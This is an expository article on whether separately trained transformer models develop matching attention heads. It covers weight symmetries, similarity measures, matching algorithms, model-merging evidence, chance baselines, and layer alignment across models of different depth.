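# Do Independently Trained Transformers Learn the Same Attention Heads? Evidence from Vision and Language Models

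## What is an attention head, and when do two models share one?

Almost all current language models and many vision models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses small units called attention heads to move information between positions in the sequence. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have worked out what some heads do. One kind reads from the token just before the current one. Another finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

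Such descriptions often rest on a single trained network. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. Suppose two teams train the same transformer on the same data from different seeds, and one team finds a head with a clear job. Does the other team's model have that head too? Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask nearly this question in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. If heads recur, researchers can use a catalogue from one model as a guide to the next. Otherwise, they must start again with every model, and a safety monitor built around one head may fail after retraining because the new model lacks that head.

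Deciding whether two models share an attention head requires a definition of "the same head." We cannot define it by comparing the two heads' weights directly, because of how a head works.

### How a head works

A transformer keeps a running vector $x_i$, the residual stream, at each position $i$. It begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the heads of a layer as independent units that read from this stream in parallel and add their results back to it.

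A head has four weight matrices. Two of them, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, turn the residual stream into short vectors known as queries and keys, often with 64 or 128 entries:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j.$$

The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ is a score for how much position $i$ reads from position $j$. The head divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of these vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

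$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

The table of all the $A_{ij}$ is the attention pattern. (The sum stops at $i$ because a language model of this type cannot read ahead. Vision models usually have no such limit.) The other two matrices fix what the head copies. $W_V$ produces a value vector at every position, the head averages the values using the weights in its pattern, and $W_O$ maps the average back to the full width of the residual stream:

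$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i.$$

The vector $h_i$ is the head output. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to $x_i$.

Take the sentence "The dog barked", with one token per word, and a head that reads from the previous token. Its attention pattern might look like this:

| Reading position | The | dog | barked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | – | – |
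| dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| barked | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) scores heads of this kind by averaging the attention weight from each token after the first to the token before it. This head would score 0.95. Its output at "barked" is almost entirely $W_O W_V x_{\text{dog}}$, which adds information about "dog" to the residual stream there for later layers to use. Depending on $W_V$ and $W_O$, that information might be the word's identity or only the fact that it is a singular noun, and the table would be the same in both cases.

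### Why comparing the weights fails

The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. The layer adds their outputs, so swapping all the matrices of head 3 with those of head 7 would not change the model's function. As Trott points out, there is therefore no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in two training runs. The layer number is more informative because layers run in sequence, but the same kind of head can still form in different layers. In Pythia-14M, a small open language model with nine published seeds, Trott found that previous-token heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4.

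The weights inside a single head are just as slippery. Written out in full, the score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j,$$

so only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ matters. Choose any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$, replace $W_K$ with $M W_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_Q$, and $M$ cancels. The simplest case appears in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026): multiply the query weights by a positive number $c$ and the key weights by $1/c$. A more dramatic one is to flip the sign of every query weight and every key weight. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights is then $-1$, the worst score possible, for two heads that compute exactly the same thing.

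The value and output projections have the same freedom. Replacing $W_V$ with $N W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$, for any invertible $N$, does not change the head's output. For a head with 64-entry vectors, $M$ and $N$ each contain 4,096 freely adjustable numbers.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem showing that, for plain attention, these changes are the only ways to rewrite a layer without changing the function it computes. The theorem assumes mild conditions, namely that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer share the same query–key product. Two layers that compute the same function must then have the same number of heads, and the heads must correspond one to one, up to reordering and the matrices $M$ and $N$. The theorem covers only exact equality, whereas separately trained models agree approximately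 at best, so whether heads are privileged units or an arbitrary way of dividing a layer has to be tested experimentally.

Rotary position encoding, which most recent language models use, reduces the query–key freedom. It rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by angles that grow with the token's position, so the score contains an extra rotation matrix between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$ that depends on how far apart the two tokens are. $M$ now cancels only if it commutes with all of those rotations. Tran and colleagues show that such an $M$ consists of $2 \times 2$ blocks, each of which rotates and rescales one pair of coordinates. In the 64-entry head, this reduces the free numbers in $M$ from 4,096 to 64. The value–output freedom is unchanged because the rotations apply only to queries and keys. Older sinusoidal encodings, which a model adds to its input, don't reduce either freedom.

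Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Heads in such a group must then share a single rotation of their values, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes. Even with these restrictions, weights still can't be compared directly, since the sign flip, for example, also works under rotary encoding.

The output vectors of heads in two separately trained models cannot be compared directly, because they are in unrelated coordinate systems. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it gives a model with the same behaviour. Layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales the stream before each layer reads it, restricts the possible rotations only a little. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that any rotation is still allowed if it leaves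 the vector of all ones in place.

Attention patterns avoid these problems because their rows and columns are positions in the text, which are the same for both models as long as both split the text into the same tokens. Bali and colleagues compare patterns for this reason.

### Three strengths of "the same head"

Two heads are the same in the weakest sense if they have the same attention pattern on a wide range of texts, meaning that they read from the same places.

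In a stricter sense, two models share a head when the two heads' outputs are the same up to a change of coordinates. A single fixed map between the residual streams must carry one head's output to the other's on every text and at every position. If the map could change with each text, almost any two heads could be made to match. Heads that match in this sense usually have similar attention patterns, but not always. Heads often put their weight on a default token when nothing relevant is present, and Elhage and colleagues note that the value vectors there tend to be small. Two heads could therefore have different default tokens, and so visibly different patterns, while adding nearly the same vectors to the stream.

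In the most demanding sense, two models share a head when it plays the same causal role in both. Removing the head (ablation) then damages the same behaviour in both models, because their later parts use its output in the same way.

The first and last of these can differ widely, as a small example shows. Models A and B each have a previous-token head in their first layer, and the two heads have identical attention patterns on every text. Both models receive "Marlow Finch opened the door. Marlow", where each name is one token. In model A, the head records at the position of "Finch" that the preceding token was "Marlow". A second-layer head builds its keys from that record, so its query at the second "Marlow" matches the key at "Finch", and it copies "Finch" as the likely next word. This second-layer head is an induction head. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer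 model relied completely on a previous-token head to determine where to attend.

Model B has no induction head. Its previous-token head feeds directly into the final prediction and helps with stock phrases, for example by making "City" more likely after "New York". Ablating the previous-token head stops model A from completing repeated names, but makes model B only a little worse at stock phrases. The two heads would still match perfectly in a comparison of attention patterns.

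Two heads with equal outputs can still have different roles. If no later head in B read the output of B's head, ablating the head would have different effects in the two models. The effects would also differ if B contained a second copy of the head that compensated for the loss of the first.

Real heads are more complicated than the toy case. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad sample of text. One early head had at least three unrelated jobs: it linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776, linked the pieces of a long word, and linked each line break to a previous one. A comparison using texts without line breaks could match this head with one in another model that only joins pieces of words, and the score would not reveal the mistake. The attention pattern alone also does not always show why a head attends to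 a token. In a middle layer, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to a seemingly irrelevant "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

Trott therefore treats matching attention behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for calling two heads the same. He adds that heads might also correspond in their position in the network, when they appear in training, the components they connect to, and the region of weight space they occupy. These similarities can strengthen the case that two heads are the same, but he thinks function is probably the only strict requirement.

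### The universality hypothesis

The idea that different models learn the same things is older than the work on attention heads. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature is a property of the input that a network detects, such as a curve in an image, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. If the claim held in its strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". They also warned that the claim could seem confirmed when two features are only correlated, as a fur detector and a dog detector would be. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) applied the idea to attention heads, first to their attention patterns and then to the circuits behind those patterns.

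Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, split the universality hypothesis in two. Strong universality holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds only that models share underlying principles, which each implements somewhat arbitrarily. For heads, the strong form implies that a head in one team's model has a counterpart in the other's. The weak form would hold if both models could copy from earlier text but divided the work differently among their heads.

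Chughtai and colleagues drew their evidence from small networks that learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for instance to add numbers modulo 113 or to compose two shuffles of five objects. The networks consistently used the same algorithm, which represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and reads off the answer. Several families of matrices would work, however, and networks trained from different seeds differed in which families they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling support for the weak form and against the strong one. Their main network had no attention heads, so the result applies to heads only by analogy.

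*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, reached the same conclusion from the evidence available at the time. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) has since re-examined a well-known counterexample, a 2023 report that networks trained on identical modular-addition data learn unrelated circuits, and found that the circuits have an equivalent underlying geometry.

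At a coarser scale, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects many findings that networks represent data in similar ways across seeds, widths and architectures, and increasingly so as they get larger and better. These findings offer some support for universality in general, but they don't settle whether models learn the same heads, because two layers can produce the same total output while dividing it differently among their heads.

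### Which models count as independent

A shared head is evidence for universality only if neither model inherited it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) defines two models as independent if their random initial weights were independent. Under this definition, two models can be independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other, meaning it learned to imitate the other's outputs, but not if they share inherited weights.

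Fine-tuned versions of one base model fail this test, because fine-tuning continues from weights in which the heads already exist. Heads shared between such models are therefore not evidence that separate training runs arrive at the same heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the heads that retrieve a user's stated opinion and the model's own answer in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both, as were nine of the ten strongest late ones. Tuning mainly strengthened the early heads. The top ten in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that heads tied to particular word tasks largely overlap between the base and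 tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reported that one circuit for tracking objects worked with high accuracy in four related models.

Inheritance can also be detected after long further training, and a model's name or size is a poor guide to it. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues could trace each layer of the smaller model to the layer it came from in the larger one. A head found in both of those models may simply have been copied.

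## How are heads in two models matched?

To match heads across two models, researchers first choose how to represent each head (by its attention pattern, its output or its weights) and score every pair of heads for similarity. They then choose a rule for turning the scores into matches. Both choices affect the result, and some combinations give high scores to heads that have little in common.

### Comparing attention patterns

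Two attention patterns on the same tokens are directly comparable. Bali and colleagues write out each head's table for a prompt as one long vector and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the attention patterns of one head from each model, always from the same layer. Attention weights are never negative, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 only when $A$ and $B$ are identical.

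The score leaves out what the heads copy. It can also be high for reasons unrelated to learning, such as the causal mask, which stops each position in a language model from reading ahead. The mask forces every head to put zeros in the same half of the table, and it forces the first token to read only itself. On a text of $n$ tokens, the cosine similarity between a previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see is $\sqrt{H_n/n}$, where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. That is 0.72 for four tokens and 0.23 for a hundred, so short prompts make unrelated heads look alike. Without the mask, the similarity would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.50 and 0.10.

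Heavy attention to the first token does more damage, and longer prompts don't cure it. Many heads rest there by default. Suppose two heads each put 0.8 of their attention on that token. One puts the remaining 0.2 on the previous token and the other puts it on the token two places back. Apart from the first few rows, each row of the comparison gives

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94,$$

although the heads never agree about anything except where to rest. Deleting the first column and rescaling each row to add up to one brings the score down to about zero. The rescaling has a cost, however. If a head puts 0.99 of its attention on the first token, the procedure magnifies the leftover 0.01 a hundredfold, noise included. A gentler remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would copy from that position, $\lVert W_O v_j\rVert$. Default tokens,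 with their small value vectors, then count for little.

### Comparing head outputs

A head's outputs include what it copies, but the two models write their outputs in unrelated coordinates, so comparing them requires a measure that allows for the change of coordinates. The matrix $X$ contains one head's outputs over many token positions, with one row per position, and $Y$ contains the same for a head of the other model. Both matrices have the mean subtracted from every column.

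Correlation is the simplest candidate. For entry $a$ of one head and entry $b$ of the other, it is

$$c_{ab} = \frac{\sum_i X_{ia} Y_{ib}}{\sqrt{\sum_i X_{ia}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i Y_{ib}^2}}.$$

A researcher then pairs up the entries so that the total correlation is as high as possible. This works if the second head has the same entries in another order, but not if it has mixtures of them. If a head has 64 uncorrelated entries of equal variance, and a second head carries the same information after a rotation that mixes the entries evenly, every correlation between an entry of one and an entry of the other is $\pm 1/8$.

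Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing relations between positions. It asks whether two positions that get similar outputs from one head also get similar outputs from the other:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either matrix leaves the value unchanged, so the two heads in the last example score 1. Directions in which the outputs vary a lot dominate the result, and a small signal that later layers depend on may hardly register.

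Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation itself (reflections count too):

$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ\rVert_F, \qquad Q^* = UV^\top \ \text{ where } \ Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a list of stretching factors. The error remaining after the rotation measures how different the heads are. The researcher can fit a new $Q$ for each pair of heads or one $Q$ for the whole model. CKA and pair-by-pair Procrustes give each pair its own change of coordinates. The choice matters because a model has only one residual stream, and later layers read all the heads in the same coordinates. Only a single shared $Q$ tests whether one fixed transformation maps every head's output to its counterpart's.

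### Comparing weights

Comparing weights needs no test inputs, but it does require removing the within-head symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, compare only the products $P = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $U = W_O W_V$, in which the adjustable matrices cancel. They also fit one rotation $R$ from model B's residual stream to model A's, by applying the Procrustes formula to the weights that read from and write to the stream. The cost of pairing head $i$ with head $j$ is then

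$$C_{ij} = \lVert P_i^A - R P_j^B R^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lVert U_i^A - R U_j^B R^\top\rVert_F^2.$$

Tran and colleagues use nearly the same cost without the rotation. They first centre each row of $P$, because adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax. In models with rotary position encoding, $P$ is the query–key product only for distance zero, so two heads could have the same $P$ and still attend to different places.

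Other measures use less of the information in the weights. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) compares the singular values (the stretching factors) of the two heads' query, key and value matrices separately, then adds up the three distances. Rotations don't affect singular values, so this method doesn't require aligning the residual streams. But singular values carry no information about direction, so two heads that read entirely different features could have the same singular values. Within-head symmetries also affect the measure, since doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights changes the singular values of both matrices.

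Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, do the reverse and keep only the directions. Each weight matrix of a head picks out a subspace of the residual stream, and they measure how far two subspaces overlap:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_k = \lVert U_1^\top U_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\theta_k$ are the angles between the subspaces, $m$ is their dimension, and the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span them. They use it to trace which heads feed which within one model, so a comparison of two models would first need the rotation $R$. Within-head symmetries leave the subspaces unchanged. So does reversing the sign of $W_O$ alone, which turns a head that promotes a word into one that suppresses it. The score also needs a reference point, for which Yamagiwa and colleagues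 use random subspaces. In GPT-2 small, where $m$ is 64 and the residual stream has 768 entries, two random subspaces overlap by $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ on average, out of a possible 64.

Two heads can also score as very different on any weight measure yet behave alike on real text, because weights determine how a head would respond to any input, including inputs that the rest of the model never produces.

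### From scores to pairs

Suppose that model A has heads A1 to A3, model B has heads B1 to B3, and the similarities are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Best match pairs each head in model A with the head in model B that has the highest number in its row. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B2, and B3 is left unmatched. The average is $(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.73$. The result depends on which model comes first. Starting from B, the best matches for B1, B2 and B3 are A1, A1 and A3, with an average of 0.63. Only A1 and B1 are each other's best match.

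One-to-one assignment pairs each head with exactly one head in the other model so that the total score is as high as possible. Here the best solution pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average of $(0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.60$. A1 is not paired with B1, its best match, because A2 has no other good match. Picking the strongest remaining pair at each step would start with A1 and B1 and end with an average of only 0.50. With 12 heads in each model there are about 479 million possible assignments. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, and the number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the number of heads.

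Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared best match with one-to-one assignment on the neurons of four image-recognition networks trained from different random weights. The two rules agreed for most neurons. Where they disagreed, the partner forced by one-to-one assignment was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent faces and the other five, which would leave the sixth with a nearly unrelated partner. Best match hides this difference in number, while one-to-one assignment makes it look as though the sixth neuron had learned something unique. Some neurons had no good partner under either rule. In the first layer, best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3.

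For heads, a many-to-one match can even be exact. Theus and colleagues point out that a head can be split into two heads with the same attention pattern, one adding a fraction $\alpha$ of the original output and the other adding $1 - \alpha$. The layer's function stays the same, but a one-to-one rule can match only one of the two heads to the original.

Optimal transport allows such splits. It treats the $m$ heads of model A as piles of equal mass, the $n$ heads of model B as holes of equal size, and looks for the plan $T$ that moves the mass with the highest total similarity:

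$$\max_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, s_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac1m, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac1n.$$

When both models have the same number of heads, a one-to-one assignment is always among the best plans, so the example again gives 0.60. If model B had only B1 and B2, the best plan would send A2 to B1, send A3 to B2, and split A1 equally between B1 and B2, for a total of 0.68. Many implementations add a term that rewards spreading the mass across more pairs. In the limit, where this term dominates, the plan matches every head in one model equally with every head in the other, so it no longer shows which heads correspond. In the three-by-three example, that plan scores 0.44, the average of the table.

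### What model merging adds

Much of the work on matching heads comes from model merging, which tries to combine two trained models by averaging their weights. Averaging two heads that do different jobs gives a head that does neither, so matching has to come first. The usual measure of success is the loss barrier, the worst extra error on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B'\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

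$L$ is the model's error on test data, and $\theta_B'$ is model B after a reordering or change of coordinates that should leave its function intact. (Some papers subtract a weighted average of the two errors instead.)

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, used five models trained from different seeds, all versions of BERT, which predicts hidden words. They recorded each head's output just before $W_O$. For every pair of heads, they found the reordering of output entries with the highest total correlation and used that total as the pair's score in a one-to-one assignment. The barrier was 3.71 with matched heads, 4.13 when every head kept its number, 3.97 when entries could move freely between heads, and 4.31 when they simply averaged the attention weights. One would expect this ranking if heads correspond but in a different order, but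 the evidence is weak because the standard errors are between 0.20 and 0.25 and a barrier of 3.71 still means a badly damaged model.

After the alignment, the average correlation between paired entries was no higher than 0.3. The heads may differ that much, but the low figure may also be partly due to the measure, because reordering entries can't undo a rotation inside a head. Verma and Elbayad also tried reordering the entries of the residual stream, and every version did worse than keeping the original order.

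In *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*, Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (2023) doubted that a one-to-one match between heads had to exist. They joined the query matrices of all heads in a layer into one matrix, did the same for keys and values, and used optimal transport to match individual units. They merged two vision transformers that each classified 92.3% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The merged model classified 60.87% correctly with soft matches, 24.50% with strict one-to-one matches and 7.59% with plain averaging.

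Imfeld and colleagues found that soft matching helped the merged model more than strict matching did, but this doesn't show that heads correspond only in fractions. They matched units inside the heads, and both methods could mix units from different heads, so the heads may not have been responsible for the improvement. The advantage also shrank when they merged five models, to 46.56% for soft matching against 43.28% for strict matching.

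Rinaldi and colleagues call this mixing "head contamination". Once a head contains units from several original heads, the layer no longer computes its old function. Their spectral method therefore first pairs whole heads one-to-one by their singular values, then reorders entries only within each pair. They tested it by transferring fine-tuning between two versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, which had been trained on different data. They fine-tuned one version on a task, computed the change in its weights, reordered that change according to the matching, and added it to the other version.

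On a satellite-image task, this raised the second model's accuracy by 4.95 points from 49.02%. The gain was 2.22 points with the heads in their original order, and only 1.32 with an exhaustive search, which tried every combination and kept the pairs whose weights fitted best after reordering. On house numbers, the gains were 3.64 points with the first method, 0.24 with the original order and 3.39 with the exhaustive search. The exhaustive search directly maximises weight similarity, but on satellite images it did worse than no matching, so a higher match score need not mean a better match. Even the best pairing transferred only a small part of the skill, since the fine-tuned originals scored above 95% on both tasks.

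Tran and colleagues tested the choice of head order most directly. Their method chooses the order by one-to-one assignment on the two weight products, then aligns the matrices inside each matched pair. They used six-layer vision transformers and BERT models with four heads per layer, which allows only 24 orders. For ten pairs of models in each setting, they completed the alignment under every order and ranked the orders by loss barrier. The chosen order had an average rank between 2.2 and 4.7, where a random choice would average 12.5. Its barrier exceeded the lowest one by less than 5% of the gap between the best order and plain averaging.

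That is good evidence that the method finds the right head order when one exists, but much weaker evidence that independent models share heads. Tran and colleagues reset and retrained only the first attention layer and froze everything else, so the retrained heads read the same inputs and their output had to work with the same later layers. When they reset the whole model, merging worked only on small datasets. It failed on ImageNet, a large image collection, and on three large text collections, with every head order they tried.

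However, a merge can fail even when the heads correspond. In the four-head models, the full method left 7% to 11% of the barrier of plain averaging. Using the same head order but skipping the alignment inside the matched pairs left 41% to 96%. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, found an even larger contrast in whole models. They chose the head order by weight matching and kept it fixed while using training to adjust the rotations of the residual stream and the matrices inside each head.

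| Pair of models | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Same head order, learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The numbers are loss barriers. ViT-Base is a vision transformer, and each Pythia pair consists of one language model trained on a large text collection and one trained on the same collection with duplicates removed. The head order found by weight matching supports an almost smooth path between the two models once the other coordinates are aligned, even though the heads seem to have nothing in common when judged by weight matching alone. When Li and Shen let training change the head order as well, no assignment changed. Theus and colleagues had already found that learned alignment left the head order essentially as weight matching had set it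 in smaller models, while reducing the barrier to zero for small vision transformers and from 1.57 to 0.41 for a six-layer GPT-2.

Successful merging is therefore indirect support for a correspondence between heads. Learned alignment has many adjustable numbers, and Li and Shen tuned them on the training part of the same text collection that they used for testing. For Pythia-160M, a mixture one tenth of the way along the line predicted that text better than either original model did, which suggests that the tuning had partly adapted the mixture to the text. Performance on other tasks clearly fell. The merged Pythia-1B answered 64.4% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 83.9% for an original. The result also varies between model families, and a pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models still had a barrier of 1.53.

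Merging also tests all the heads at once, so a head that hardly affects the loss can have the wrong partner without visibly raising it. A sharper experiment would start from a deliberately wrong head order, run the same learned alignment, and see whether the barrier stays high. Theus and colleagues came close when they started the alignment of small vision transformers without any prior matching. A barrier remained after 15 passes through the data, whereas one or two passes were enough after weight matching. But the neurons and the residual stream also started unmatched, so the heads may not have caused the difference.

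### What to compare a match score with

How much a similarity of 0.7 means depends on what unrelated heads would score under the same procedure. One possible baseline is the score between two untrained models, but their attention patterns can match almost perfectly. If the starting weights are small, all the query–key scores are near zero, so the softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the positions the causal mask allows, and all heads have nearly the same attention table. This control shows that the measure gives high scores to heads that have learned nothing. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would make no sense, because training moves heads away from this common starting point.

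Another baseline shuffles the heads, pairing each one with a random head from the same layer of the other trained model. This keeps any similarity that all trained heads share, including their tendency to attend to the first token. In the three-by-three example, random one-to-one pairings average 0.44. The matched score of 0.60 is higher, partly because it is the best of six possible pairings.

This upward bias grows with the number of candidates, so larger models, which have more heads, tend to get higher match scores even when their heads are no more similar. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 12 candidates will then average about 0.56. If the search covers all 144 heads of a model the size of GPT-2 small, the best will average about 0.66, even though no head has a true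 counterpart.

Researchers can remove part of this bias by choosing the pairs on one set of texts and scoring them on a held-out set, so that a chance resemblance on the first set doesn't raise the score. Verma and Elbayad did something similar when they computed correlations on books and measured the loss barrier on Wikipedia articles. The two sets should also contain different kinds of text, because if a head has several functions, two samples of the same kind may miss the same ones.

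A more complete correction repeats the search on data with no true correspondence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this for whole layers. It shuffles one model's inputs, using the same shuffle for every layer, so that each of its responses is paired with the other model's response to a different input. It then recomputes every similarity and takes the maximum, as in the real comparison. Repeating this many times shows how high the maximum gets by chance. The same method works for heads, as long as each repetition includes the full pairing step.

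*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) turns such a distribution into an adjusted score. Let $\tau$ be a threshold that only a small share of the shuffled scores exceed, and let $s_{\max}$ be the highest possible score. Then

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau}\right).$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and any match that chance could explain scores 0. With a threshold of 0.60, the best-match average of 0.73 in the example would fall to 0.33.

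Shuffling the texts can hide matches between heads whose attention patterns depend on position. A previous-token head has almost the same pattern on every text of a given length, so it remains similar to a previous-token head in the other model after the shuffle. That similarity raises the threshold, and the adjusted score falls to zero even when the two heads match perfectly. Shuffled texts are therefore suitable for heads whose attention depends on the words themselves, but positional heads require the comparison with random partners.

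## How are layers aligned when the models differ in depth?

Layer 6 of a 12-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 24-layer model. If each of the first 12 layers does the same computation in both models and the deeper model then does more, the counterpart is layer 6. If the deeper model spreads the same computation over all 24 layers, the counterpart is layer 12, or layers 11 and 12 together. A search confined to the wrong layer will miss a matching head, even one only a few layers away. The problem can also arise between models of equal depth. Trott's previous-token heads, for example, formed in different layers in different runs.

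In the following example, model A has two layers and model B has three. Each number measures how badly two layers fit, with 0 being a perfect fit.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A1 clearly belongs with B1 and A2 with B3. The methods below differ in what they do with B2.

### Equal relative depth

The simplest rule pairs layers by relative depth alone, so that layer 6 of 12 goes with layer 12 of 24. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this rule on two independently trained language models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, and they concluded that the deeper model spreads the same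 kind of computation over more layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports a similar spread of computation over more layers in transformers of various depths trained on the same data, provided they have enough layers for the task.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They fed 2,048 web texts to each model. For each text at each layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. Two layers count as similar if their lists overlap. For a text about ice climbing, the lists from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven texts. The lists from layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, none of which were on the list from Llama's layer 10. Across all the models, the most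 similar layers were at roughly proportional depths.

The correspondence is only rough, however. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the first two layers in that example are 31% and 48% of the way through their models. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, with 80 and 32 layers, depart from the rule more systematically. Wolfram and Schein found that their early layers correspond almost one to one, so layer 10 of Mistral matches a layer somewhere near layer 10 of Llama, rather than layer 25 as relative depth would predict. The middle layers of Llama correspond to far fewer layers of Mistral, and the late layers are all so similar that they are hard to match. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size need much the same early layers to parse their input, while small models can do the more abstract work of the middle layers in fewer layers.

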